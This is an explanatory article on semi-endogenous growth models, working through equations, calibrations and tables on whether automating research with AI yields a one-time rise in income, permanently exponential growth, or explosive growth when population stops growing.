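# Whether AI can produce unbounded or permanently exponential economic growth in semi-endogenous models

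## What is a semi-endogenous growth model, and what would count as unbounded growth?

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives long-run growth, but new ideas become harder to find, so lasting growth needs a research input that keeps growing. The growth is endogenous in that it comes from research inside the economy rather than from technological progress assumed from outside. It is only semi-endogenous because the long-run rate depends on something the model takes as given, usually population growth. Charles I. Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) set out the version that most later work starts from.

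Artificial intelligence matters in these models because the research input has so far consisted of people, whose number grows slowly and may stop growing. If machines can do research, or make the goods that pay for it, the input could grow as fast as investment allows. Economists who model this change have reached very different results. Trammell and Korinek's survey of this literature, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), lists a permanently higher growth rate, growth that accelerates forever, output that becomes infinite at a finite date, and even growth that is slower than before.

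### Ideas as an input that everyone can use at once

The theory rests on the non-rivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salts, minerals and a little sugar in water that saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Treating one more child takes more salt and sugar, but nobody has to discover the recipe again. Similarly, a million workers need a million computers, but the same spreadsheet code can run on all of them.

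This implies increasing returns to scale. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and staff and running it from the same blueprints. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it. Because everyone can use every idea, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for capital it depends on the amount per worker. A larger population adds more ideas to that stock.

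In the simplest version of the model, labour and ideas make all goods:

Y = A · L_Y

Here Y is output, L_Y is the number of people making goods, and A is the stock of ideas, measured so that A doubles when output per goods worker doubles. If a constant share of the population makes goods, income per person grows at the same rate as A.

### The idea production function

The other people do research, and a second equation turns their work into new ideas:

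growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how many more ideas are found when research input rises at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. At λ = 0.5, they find only 41% more, because many of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If A doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage they add to A falls to half its earlier level at β = 1 and to an eighth at β = 3.

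Many papers instead write the equation for the absolute increase in A, with an exponent φ equal to 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help a constant number of researchers add more to A each year, but not enough to keep its percentage growth rate constant. When β exceeds 1, the absolute additions shrink too. Estimates fall on both sides of 1. Assuming λ is 1, Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the United States economy as a whole.

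### The long-run growth rate

On a balanced growth path every quantity grows at a constant rate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the product R^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant too, although R and A are both growing. The first factor rises at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of A. They cancel when the two are equal. If a constant share of the population does research, R grows at the population growth rate n, and so

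long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

With population growth of 1% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas and income per person grow by a third of a percent a year. An economy that strays from the path tends to return to it, because when A has run ahead of the number of researchers, further advances are hard and growth slows. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) proved that an economy with capital and research spending converges from any starting point when existing knowledge helps research on balance and returns diminish strongly enough. If existing knowledge hinders research enough and old knowledge goes obsolete, the model economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. They present the parameter values that produce the more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not as a description of any actual economy.

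The share of people doing research does not appear in the formula. Suppose the world permanently doubles that share, with the same parameter values as before. The growth rate of ideas immediately doubles, from 0.33% to 0.67% a year, but the extra ideas make the next ones harder to find, and the rate gradually falls back. Jones's formula for the speed of this adjustment implies that half of the extra growth disappears after about 40 years. In the end, A is 26% above its old path and grows at its old rate, which economists call a level effect.

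A third of a percent is far below the roughly 2% a year that American income per person has grown for 150 years. In his 2022 review, Jones attributes the gap to a long transition. By his accounting, population growth contributed only about 20% of US growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of resources and a growing share of people in research worldwide, none of which can continue forever. He also warns against applying the formula to individual countries, since Luxembourg and Singapore do not depend on their own researchers' inventions for growth.

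### Why Jones replaced Romer's equation

Jones modified a 1990 model by Paul Romer in which the growth rate of A is proportional to the human capital in research (β = 0 and λ = 1 in the notation above). A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth forever. Romer acknowledged that, because he had made the output of new ideas proportional to A, unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

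Romer kept the population constant. If it grows, and the number of researchers rises with it by 1% a year, then growth proportional to that number doubles its rate about every 70 years. Jones argued in 1995 that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. Later data also show productivity growth in the United States holding steady or declining while research effort has risen considerably. Setting β above zero removes the contradiction. More researchers then raise the level of income, but lasting exponential growth requires their number to keep growing.

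Some economists found this hard to accept because it means that research subsidies don't affect the long-run growth rate and that exponential growth is impossible with a constant population. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others proposed a different fix. In their models, the number of products rises in step with the population, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and growth continues at a constant rate even if the population does not grow. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this result depends on two coincidences: β must be zero within each product line, and the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, a larger population again means faster growth. If it grows more quickly, research per product falls and long-run growth again depends on population growth.

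Every model of lasting exponential growth contains some quantity that grows in proportion to itself. In Romer's model it is the stock of ideas, and in the semi-endogenous model it is the population. A critic can object that this assumption about population is convenient too, but Jones replies that population does behave this way, because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Education does not grow in proportion to itself. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive, but the next generation gains only the same amount from its own twenty years. Much of the interest in AI is in whether machines, which can help to build more machines, could take the place of population in the model.

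### A constant number of researchers

Suppose now that the population stops growing and the number of researchers stays constant. Growth slows as A rises, yet it never quite stops. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, solving the idea production function gives

A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

and the growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t). This is a power law. With g₀ = 2% and β = 1, the stock of ideas rises by the same absolute amount every year: it triples in a century and is 21 times as large after a thousand years, when growth has dropped below 0.1% a year. With β = 3 it does not quite double in the first century and does not quite quadruple in a thousand years.

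Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) worked out this case in *When economic growth is less than exponential* because others, including Young, had dismissed it. A eventually exceeds any given number, so Young was wrong to write that without constant growth the economy's development "grinds to a halt". But the increase can be very slow. At β = 3 and a starting growth rate of 2%, A takes about 17 billion years to grow a thousandfold, which is longer than the universe has existed.

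The result also depends on somebody continuing to do the research. In the research model of Groth and colleagues, if the population is constant and the planner discounts the future at all, the planner eventually moves everyone out of research and into making goods, and income stops rising. The power law holds in that model only if the planner gives future generations the same weight as the present one. In another of their models, where knowledge is a by-product of ordinary work, the power law holds even with discounting.

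Growth is unbounded if income has no ceiling. Permanently exponential growth is a much stronger condition, because it also requires that the growth rate never fall towards zero.

### Five kinds of growth path

As β approaches zero, the power-law formula becomes exponential growth at the rate g₀. If β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find, the bracket shrinks to zero and A becomes infinite at time 1/(−β·g₀). With β = −1 and a starting rate of 2%, that takes 50 years. This is called hyperbolic growth. It can also occur when β is positive, if progress increases research input. If R rises in proportion to A^k, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λk − β), and A becomes infinite in finite time whenever λk is greater than β.

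Income may also approach a ceiling, or its growth rate may itself grow exponentially, which makes the path double-exponential. All five paths in the table start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year.

| Outcome | Equation (t in years) | Level, year 25 | Level, year 45 | Level, year 100 | Growth rate, year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded level | 2 − e^(−0.02t) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 0.5% |
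| Power law (β = 1) | 1 + 0.02t | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 1.1% |
| Exponential | e^(0.02t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 2.0% |
| Double-exponential | e^(e^(0.02t) − 1) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 595 | 4.9% |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.02t) | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite at year 50 | 20% |

After 25 years, the fastest path is less than 50% higher than the slowest, so data on income levels over that period would do little to distinguish the paths. Most of the argument therefore has to be about the parameters.

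Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, named the two fastest kinds of growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. Double-exponential growth is the standard example, but a growth rate that rose by one percentage point every decade forever would also qualify. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as it does on the hyperbolic path.

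Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. They take the equations to describe an economy only until land, energy or another input that has not recently limited growth begins to do so. Groth and colleagues, following Robert Solow, likewise allow hyperbolic growth only as a temporary phase.

### Automation and the elasticity of substitution

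To put AI into these equations, economists usually divide work into tasks. In a model by Joseph Zeira that Aghion and colleagues adopt, people perform each task until it is automated, after which a unit of capital does the work of a unit of labour. AI extends automation to more tasks, continuing a process that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. The same approach works for research, where machines already sequence genomes, analyse data and solve equations.

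What the machines achieve depends on how well an abundance of one task makes up for a scarcity of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are gross complements. Food and other goods are gross complements, so people spent a smaller share of their income on food as it became abundant. When σ is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes. Factory-made goods were gross substitutes for handmade ones, and took a growing share of spending as they became plentiful.

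Take a drug laboratory with two tasks. Machines analyse data, in the amount M, and people run trials on patients, in the amount H. With equal weights on the two, output is

Y = (½·M^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose M and H both start at 1, so output is also 1, and the machines' analysis then increases a hundredfold while the trials don't change.

- At σ = 0.5 output rises to 1.98, and no amount of further analysis can bring it above 2. The trials are the weak link.
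- At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes the square root of M times H, and output rises to 10. It has no ceiling, but each doubling of M adds only 41%.
- At σ = 2 output rises to about 30. With M at 10,000 it is about 2,550, and from there on it grows almost in proportion to M. The laboratory could do without the trials altogether.

The same three cases determine how investment in machines affects growth without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with a constant workforce that saves a constant share of its output, and they ignore depreciation. If σ between capital and labour is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. If it is exactly 1, output grows without bound but at a declining rate. If it is above 1, accumulating capital can sustain exponential growth by itself. They note that estimates of this σ have been well below 1.

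Aghion and colleagues also take σ below 1 as the natural case for tasks, for two reasons. First, in Zeira's version, where σ = 1, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads, but in the United States both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Second, a σ above 1 in research would have stranger consequences. Human researchers would be unnecessary even today, and under fairly general conditions ordinary investment would drive incomes to infinity at a finite date even if no further tasks were automated.

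## When does AI bring only a one-time rise in the level of income?

If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and people still have to do the rest, AI can raise income a great deal without changing its long-run growth rate. Aghion and colleagues derived this result from the task model, with σ below 1 and β above zero. Income could rise by anything from a few percent to many times today's level, and the rise could take most of a century.

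### Why the remaining researchers set the pace

Suppose people do every research task at first, so that research input R equals the number of researchers, H. Machines then take over a share b of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the others. There are M machines, each of which does as much as one researcher. Every automated task now has M/b machines working on it, and every other task has H/(1 − b) people. The formula for the drug laboratory becomes

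R = [b·(M/b)^ρ + (1 − b)·(H/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate. R then approaches

H · (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The upper limit on R does not depend on the number of machines. At σ = 0.5, with half the tasks automated, R is twice H with one machine per researcher, 3.6 times H with ten, and 3.96 times H with a hundred. It cannot exceed 4 times H, however many machines are added.

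One of the two doublings in that factor of 4 comes from having twice as many people work on each remaining task. The other works like average speed on a journey. A traveller who covers half the distance in no time doubles her average speed, but she can raise it further only by going faster on the other half.

As the economy grows, machines become more plentiful relative to researchers, and R gets close to its ceiling. R then grows only as fast as H. If H grows with the population, ideas grow at λn/β in the long run, the same rate as before automation. In the model by Le Van and colleagues, research efficiency and saving likewise change only the long-run level of output.

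The same automation raises growth only temporarily when β is positive, but would raise it permanently if β were 0, as in Romer's model. For example, suppose β = 0, λ = 1, and a constant number of researchers had been producing growth of 2% a year. Quadrupling R would then permanently raise growth to 8% a year.

The result also depends on σ. At σ = 1, Aghion and colleagues found that a single step of automation raises long-run growth even when β is positive, because machines never stop adding to research and their number grows with output. The long-run growth rate of ideas becomes λn/(β − λb). For λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1%, automating half the tasks raises this rate from 0.33% to 0.40% a year, a small but permanent increase. Automation that never stops has a different effect, since each further step raises the ceiling on R again.

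### How large the rise can be

Setting the growth rate of ideas to a constant g in the idea production function and solving for A gives

A = (θ/g)^(1/β) · R^(λ/β)

A permanent fourfold rise in R therefore eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 4^(λ/β). Charles Jones estimates that λ/β is about a third for the United States economy, so the stock of ideas would end up 1.6 times as large as it would have been without the rise. In the simple model, income per person rises by the same factor.

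The result changes greatly with the share of automation and the value of σ. Assuming λ/β = 1/3, the table shows how many times larger the stock of ideas eventually becomes with abundant machines than if people did all the research.

| Share of research tasks automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 99% | 7.7 | 22 | 2,154 |

Automating 99% of research tasks at σ = 0.5 would raise the level of income slightly more than 20-fold on top of ordinary growth, but would not permanently raise the growth rate. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 150 years to become 20 times richer.

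Some evidence supports σ = 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found values below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, they inferred the elasticity from differences between the people working on a project, not between machines, and the two may differ.

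Benjamin Jones also starts from today's laboratories, assuming that machines account for a third of research spending and do half of the tasks. If AI then took over a quarter of the tasks people still do, and all the machines became infinitely productive, the same budget would at first produce progress four times as fast. If AI took over 90% of those tasks, progress would be 225 times as fast. At λ/β = 1/3, the stock of ideas would in the long run be 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been in the first case, and 6 times as large in the second.

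Both figures are upper limits, and a factor of 2.25 in each comes from improving the machines that laboratories already have. Many of these machines are microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which better software can't make infinitely productive. If AI could do only half of the existing machine tasks and none of the human ones, unlimited intelligence would speed progress by 44%, and the stock of ideas would end up about 13% larger.

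### How long the transition lasts

Let g* be the long-run growth rate of ideas and g the current one. The idea production function implies that g falls at a proportional rate of β·(g − g*), so when g is close to g*, the gap closes at a rate of about β·g* a year. With β = 3 and long-run growth of 1%, the gap closes at about 3% a year and halves in about 23 years.

A large gap closes faster at first. The next table tracks the example with σ = 0.5 and half the tasks automated. It assumes that λ is 1, that the number of researchers grows by 3% a year (which β = 3 requires for long-run growth of 1%), and that machines are abundant from the start.

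| Years after automation | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.21 |
| 25 | 1.5% | 1.37 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.04% | 1.57 |
| Long run | 1.0% | 1.59 |

More than half of the extra growth disappears within ten years, but growth is still noticeably above its old rate after 50. Someone with only the first 25 years of data could easily mistake this for growth falling from an early peak to a permanently higher rate.

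Because g* equals λ/β times the growth rate of research input, the speed of adjustment, β·g*, equals λ times that growth rate. Growth in the human workforce therefore determines both the speed of adjustment and the eventual growth rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year instead of 3%, the half-life of a small gap is 69 years. If the number of researchers is constant, growth falls toward zero, but the stock of ideas still approaches 1.59 times what it would have been.

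Long transitions are common in growth models. In a lecture on semi-endogenous growth, Charles Jones recalled an early paper in which Anthony Atkinson asked "How long is the long run?" Atkinson computed the adjustment in three growth models and found, in part, that it can take very long.

### Ten million virtual researchers

The factor of 4 assumes that machines are plentiful. Trammell and Korinek calculate how many there could be from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months over the previous six years.

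Suppose it continued to do so for some years and then stopped, and that all the chips did research. The eventual rise in the stock of ideas would depend heavily on how much of the research work the chips could do. The table shows this rise, again with σ = 0.5 and λ/β = 1/3, and with the number of human researchers held at 10 million.

| Years of further doubling | Virtual researchers | If they can do every research task | If they can do half the tasks |
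|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 5 | 640 million | 4.0 times | 1.58 times |
| 10 | 41 billion | 16 times | 1.59 times |

The columns match at 10 million chips because machines and people can split the tasks evenly, which doubles the workforce. Beyond that, adding chips that can do only half the tasks soon produces almost no additional ideas. Adding chips that can do every task also has diminishing returns, since 4,000 times as many researchers produce only 16 times as many ideas in the long run, but there is no upper limit on the number of ideas.

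This count is generous, because it assumes software is as efficient as a brain and most chips will have other work to do. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American output, so there is room to buy much more of it. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect automated research to bring a period of rapid growth, even if it can't sustain that growth by itself. They add that the burst might not end in practice, because faster research would bring forward machines that can do all other work as well, and people would then no longer make the goods.

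### Three ways to add AI to the idea production function

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) asked whether AI could make up for a population that stops growing. Writing in January 2024, they regarded machines that could fully replace people as science fiction, so they modelled AI as something that makes human researchers more productive. In all three of their models, AI is a stock of knowledge (written B here), such as algorithms, alongside the traditional stock A.

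In one model, AI helps researchers run many trials in parallel and discard dead ends early. λ then rises with the logarithm of B, the level of AI, which grows at a rate set outside the model. If the number of researchers, R, grows, the growth rate of ideas rises without limit. If R shrinks, growth collapses. If R is constant, ideas can grow at a constant positive rate forever. That rate should be lower when ideas are harder to find (a higher β), but the published formula has β in the numerator instead of the denominator. Setting R constant in the preceding equations gives the correct growth rate, which is proportional to ln R times the growth rate of AI, divided by β.

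The result is more than a one-time rise in the level of income, but the growth follows directly from the assumptions that AI improves exponentially without any investment and that λ has no upper limit. Almeida and colleagues concluded that they needed to model where AI comes from.

Their main model therefore has two idea production functions. AI multiplies the work of traditional researchers, and traditional knowledge multiplies the work of AI researchers:

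growth rate of A = (B·R₁)^λ · A^(−β)

growth rate of B = (A·R₂)^λ′ · B^(−β′)

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of people in the two kinds of research, and λ′ and β′ are the AI counterparts of λ and β, which apply to traditional ideas. For the United States, they took β = 3.1 from an economy-wide estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and β′ = 0.4 from the same group's work on semiconductors. They set λ and λ′ to 0.8, then varied the difficulty parameters and the growth rate of the number of researchers.

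| β | β′ | Growth in researchers | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | +1% | Traditional ideas settle at 1.6% growth, AI at 5.2% |
| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | Traditional ideas settle at −1.6%, AI at −5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | Explosion, unless the economy starts on one exact path |
| −1 | −2 | +1% | Explosion |
| −1 | −2 | −1% | Explosion |

All the explosions occur where β′ is negative, meaning that each advance in AI makes further proportional advances easier. The paper concludes from this that an explosion needs very particular and perhaps unlikely parameter values, and that it is not imminent.

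In the calibrated case with a growing population, however, AI raises the growth rate of traditional ideas. They would grow at λn/β, or 0.26% a year, if B stopped growing, but they grow at 1.6% with AI. Growth still depends on population, but the feedback between the two kinds of research means that each percentage point of population growth adds about six times as much to the growth of traditional ideas.

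The negative growth rates in the second row can't occur, because nothing in the equations destroys ideas. As the number of researchers shrank, growth would instead fall towards zero and the stocks would level off. For a similar reason, the two explosions with a shrinking population require growth to start fast enough. Otherwise, the researchers disappear before the feedback becomes strong enough to cause an explosion.

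Almeida and colleagues also ran the model with official projections of the American population. As population growth falls from 0.5% a year to just below zero over the century, the corresponding long-run growth rate falls from 0.8% to −0.1% for traditional ideas and from nearly 3% to −0.5% for AI. But the economy approaches these long-run rates slowly. In the simulation, growth surges for about ten years, especially in AI, and then slows. At the end of the century, traditional ideas are still growing by 2.6% a year and AI by 9%.

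The height of the surge means little because it depends on the units used to count ideas and researchers, and the equations contain no constant to convert those units. With different published estimates (β = 0.2, β′ = 0.14 and both λs at 0.1), the surge is smaller and lasts longer, and long-run growth again falls with population.

In the remaining model, AI helps people find useful combinations of existing knowledge. The difficulty parameter for traditional ideas falls as AI knowledge increases relative to traditional knowledge, and could reach zero. In the simulations, the ratio between the two stocks settles down, so growth overshoots for a while but doesn't explode. The reported long-run growth rate starts near 15% a year and falls to nearly −3% as population growth declines. The 15% is hard to reconcile with the model's equation for AI. With the chosen parameters and population growth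 of 0.5%, the only constant rate at which AI knowledge can grow is about 0.36%.

### Research that output can buy

In the two-stock model, a 1% rise in B eventually raises A by λ/β percent, and a 1% rise in A eventually raises B by λ′/β′ percent. One round of the feedback therefore multiplies an initial gain by

(λ/β) · (λ′/β′)

If both difficulty parameters are positive and the product is below 1, successive rounds get smaller and growth settles down. If the product is above 1, the rounds get larger and growth explodes, even though ideas are getting harder to find in both kinds of research. Growth can therefore explode without the negative β′ used in the explosive scenarios.

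In the US calibration, the product is 0.26 × 2, or 0.52. But Charles Jones's lower estimate for chips (β = 0.2 at λ = 1) makes λ′/β′ equal to 5, and multiplying this by his economy-wide ratio of a third gives 1.67. A constant number of researchers would then be enough for an explosion, although a slow one. If the stock of traditional ideas initially grew at 2% a year and AI grew 3.3 times as fast, both stocks would become infinite after 150 years. The estimate for chips may not apply to AI, and it attributes to semiconductor researchers progress that other industries may have contributed to. Still, the negative result depends on λ′/β′, which differs by a factor of 2.5 between two readings of Moore's law.

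Whether the rise in income is one-time also depends on how AI accumulates. In the two-stock model, people produce all the AI knowledge, and R₁ and R₂ grow only with the population. A richer economy can't buy more research because machines can't replace researchers. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they left out physical capital and suggest adding it in future work.

The effect of adding it is easy to calculate. Suppose machines replace people in both kinds of research, people still make the goods, and the number of machines grows in proportion to output. With a constant population, output is proportional to A, so R₁ and R₂ are as well. In the equation for traditional ideas, the exponent on A changes from −3.1 to −2.3. In the equation for AI it doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. With every other parameter as the authors set it, one round of the feedback now multiplies a gain by

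(0.8/2.3) · (1.6/0.4) = 1.39

and the economy that used to settle down explodes without any population growth. If machines and people both remained in research with an elasticity of exactly 1 between them, the change would come once machines had a weight of 62.5%. With σ below 1, people would have to leave research entirely, because any essential human task would hold R to the growth rate of the workforce again.

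This change weakens the claim that AI can't accelerate growth indefinitely by itself more than it weakens the claim that an explosion is not imminent. Allowing for the time it takes to accumulate machines, an economy whose traditional ideas initially grow at 2% a year would need about 300 years to reach infinite output.

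## Can AI keep growth exponential when the population stops growing?

AI could keep growth exponential with a constant population if machines kept taking over research tasks forever and the difficulty parameter β were below 1. At the economy-wide estimate of β = 3, growth would fade even if this automation continued, because the economy could not build machines fast enough to do the newly automated work.

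### What a shrinking population does to growth

With a constant number of researchers, income follows a power law, which slows but has no ceiling. A population that shrinks forever does impose a ceiling. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out this case because fertility in the high-income countries has dropped to about 1.7 children per woman, and a constant population needs slightly more than two. If the number of researchers falls at a rate η, the stock of ideas approaches

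A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/(λη))^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are its starting level and growth rate. Suppose ideas grow by 1% a year today and the population shrinks by 1% a year. With β = 3 and λ = 1, income per person ends up about 60% above its present level. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, which fit the same data, it ends up about 90% higher. Half of the rise comes within the first 50 to 75 years. Romer's equation (β = 0) doesn't avoid the ceiling either, though it puts it at 2.7 times today's income. And if old knowledge also decayed at a constant rate, income would eventually fall.

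Higher birth rates could prevent this, but perhaps not if they come late. In one version of the model, Jones lets a planner choose how many children people have. If the planner takes over while productivity is still growing reasonably fast, population and income both grow forever. If society waits until productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, the planner lets the population dwindle, because each person already has so much knowledge that one more child's ideas would add little.

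More of the people already alive could also become researchers. The world has more than 7 billion people and fewer than 10 million full-time researchers. In his review of the same year, Jones calculates that a sevenfold increase in researchers, as China, India and other countries develop, would raise income by 91% in the long run. This would be a large gain in the level of income, but it would not permanently raise the growth rate. In rich countries, growth in research employment slowed from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% between 2003 and 2018. Jones names AI as a possible way to sustain growth in both papers.

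### Automation that never stops

A single step of automation raises the ceiling on research input once. Aghion and colleagues also considered automation that continues indefinitely, with machines taking over a constant fraction q of the research tasks that people still do each year. If q is 1%, people's share of the tasks falls to half after 69 years, a tenth after 230 and a hundredth after 460, but it never reaches zero.

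When machines are abundant, research input approaches H · (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where H is the number of human researchers and b the automated share of tasks. Since 1 − b now shrinks by a fraction q every year, research input grows even if H does not. Its growth rate due to automation is

g_C = q/(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5 and q = 1%, the same number of people do 2% more effective research each year. Automation then does the work that population growth does in the standard model. Effective research grows at g_C + n, where n is population growth, and if λ is 1, as Aghion and colleagues assume,

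long-run growth rate of ideas = (g_C + n)/β

With a constant population, β = 0.5 and g_C = 2%, ideas grow by 4% a year forever.

Keeping growth exponential this way requires automation to continue indefinitely without ever being complete. If it stopped, or if new tasks for people appeared as fast as machines took over old ones, the automated share of tasks would settle at a constant and the economy would get only a level effect. The few tasks left to people keep growth steady in this example. If those were automated too, research would no longer depend on the number of people, and at β = 0.5 growth would explode.

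Aghion and colleagues found a similar result for the production of goods. In their simulation, the workforce is constant, automation is the only form of technological progress, and output growth settles at 2% a year. Machines end up doing almost all the tasks, but capital receives only about a third of income. Workers receive the rest because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. The result fails if automation is too fast relative to saving. Capital then becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100%.

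### Whether there are enough machines

Research can run short of machines in the same way. The formula (g_C + n)/β holds only if machines stay abundant, meaning that the number of machines per researcher grows faster than g_C. Aghion and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and say that it holds, for example, when β is below 1.

In their research model, output equals ideas times labour, so it grows at the growth rate of ideas plus n. If the stock of machines grows in proportion to output, the number of machines per researcher grows at the same rate as ideas. That rate, (g_C + n)/β, exceeds g_C only if

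n > (β − 1)·g_C

With β = 0.5 and a constant population, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition holds at any rate of automation. At g_C = 2%, machines per researcher grow by 4% a year, twice the required rate.

With β = 3 and g_C = 2%, the population would have to grow by more than 4% a year. If the population is constant, ideas and the number of machines per researcher each grow by at most 0.67% a year. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus of machines would be gone in about 170 years. After that, research input grows only as fast as the stock of machines, which is proportional to A. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to A^(1 − β), or A^(−2), and falls towards zero. Without machines, it would be proportional to A^(−3) and fall faster.

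Faster automation wouldn't help, because it would spread the same machines over more tasks. Laboratories would do better to keep people on some of the tasks that machines could do.

The table applies these equations to a few cases, assuming that g_C is 2% in those where automation continues and that machines are plentiful at the start.

| Population growth | β = 0.5, no automation | β = 0.5, continuous automation | β = 3, no automation | β = 3, continuous automation |
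|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2% | 6% | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Zero | Fades to zero | 4% | Fades to zero | Fades to zero, more slowly |
| −0.5% a year | Ideas reach a ceiling | 3% | Ideas reach a ceiling | Ideas reach a higher ceiling |

The 0.5% in the top row is a maximum. Once machines are scarce, the long-run growth rate is n/(β − 1), which doesn't depend on the speed of automation. If β = 3, automating research in this way should therefore produce little permanent growth, even if the population keeps growing.

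With a constant population, the condition reduces to λ > β for any value of λ, so the returns to research, λ/β, must exceed 1. Jones's estimates of β for individual technologies, which assume λ = 1, range from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips easily meet the condition, but the economy as a whole falls far short of it. The condition would be easier to meet if machines kept getting cheaper relative to other goods, as computers have, or if they also helped produce goods.

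With a constant population, automation that continues forever without ever finishing sustains exponential growth at the same parameter values at which full automation would make growth explode.

### Does exponential growth depend on a coincidence?

Even when β is low enough, exactly exponential growth without population growth requires some parameter to take one particular value, and there may be no reason to expect that it does.

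In the model by Le Van and colleagues, for example, the economy spends part of its output on research, so a richer economy can buy more research. With a constant population, growth can still be steady only if one combination of exponents is exactly zero. If ideas raise output by making labour more productive, this condition requires β to equal the exponent on research spending. Growth dies out if β is slightly higher, and if β is slightly lower, the feedback from output to research is too strong for a constant growth rate.

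Economists call the requirement that the two exponents be exactly equal a knife-edge condition. No data set could distinguish exact equality from a difference of a ten-thousandth, yet even that difference would eventually make growth either stagnate or explode.

Continuous automation also depends on an exact value. It can keep growth exponential for any β between 0 and 1, but only if automation proceeds at a particular pace. Write x for the share of research tasks that people still do, and suppose machines take over q·x^ψ of all tasks each year. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, which corresponds to ψ = 1. If ψ is any lower, people run out of tasks at a finite date and research becomes fully automatic. If ψ is any higher, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year falls toward zero, and economic growth fades with it.

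The objection is strong against a claim about permanent growth but weak against a forecast for the next hundred years. With q = 1% and σ = 0.5, people do 35% of the tasks after a century if ψ is 0.9, 37% if it is 1 and 39% if it is 1.1. Effective research is then growing by 2.2%, 2% and 1.8% a year, respectively. Nobody could tell these economies apart with real data. After a thousand years, people have just run out of tasks in the first economy, while in the third the growth of effective research has fallen to 1% a year, half its initial rate.

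The difficulty remains even if we give up on exponential growth. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, proved that a model needs at least one knife-edge condition to produce any reasonably smooth growth path whose form the modeller fixes in advance. The proof adds an arbitrarily small constant to the model's equations, after which the chosen path no longer solves them. He also proved that a tiny, suitably chosen change can turn any model of unbounded growth into one where growth either stays within limits or becomes infinite at a finite date.

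Power-law growth also depends on an exact value, so this dependence is a poor reason to reject one model in favour of another. It seems more useful to ask which exact value is most believable.

Jones suggests that exponential growth comes from the tendency of populations to grow in proportion to their size. In a model by Robert Lucas, human capital can replace population, but only if a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learns twice as much in each hour of school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this.

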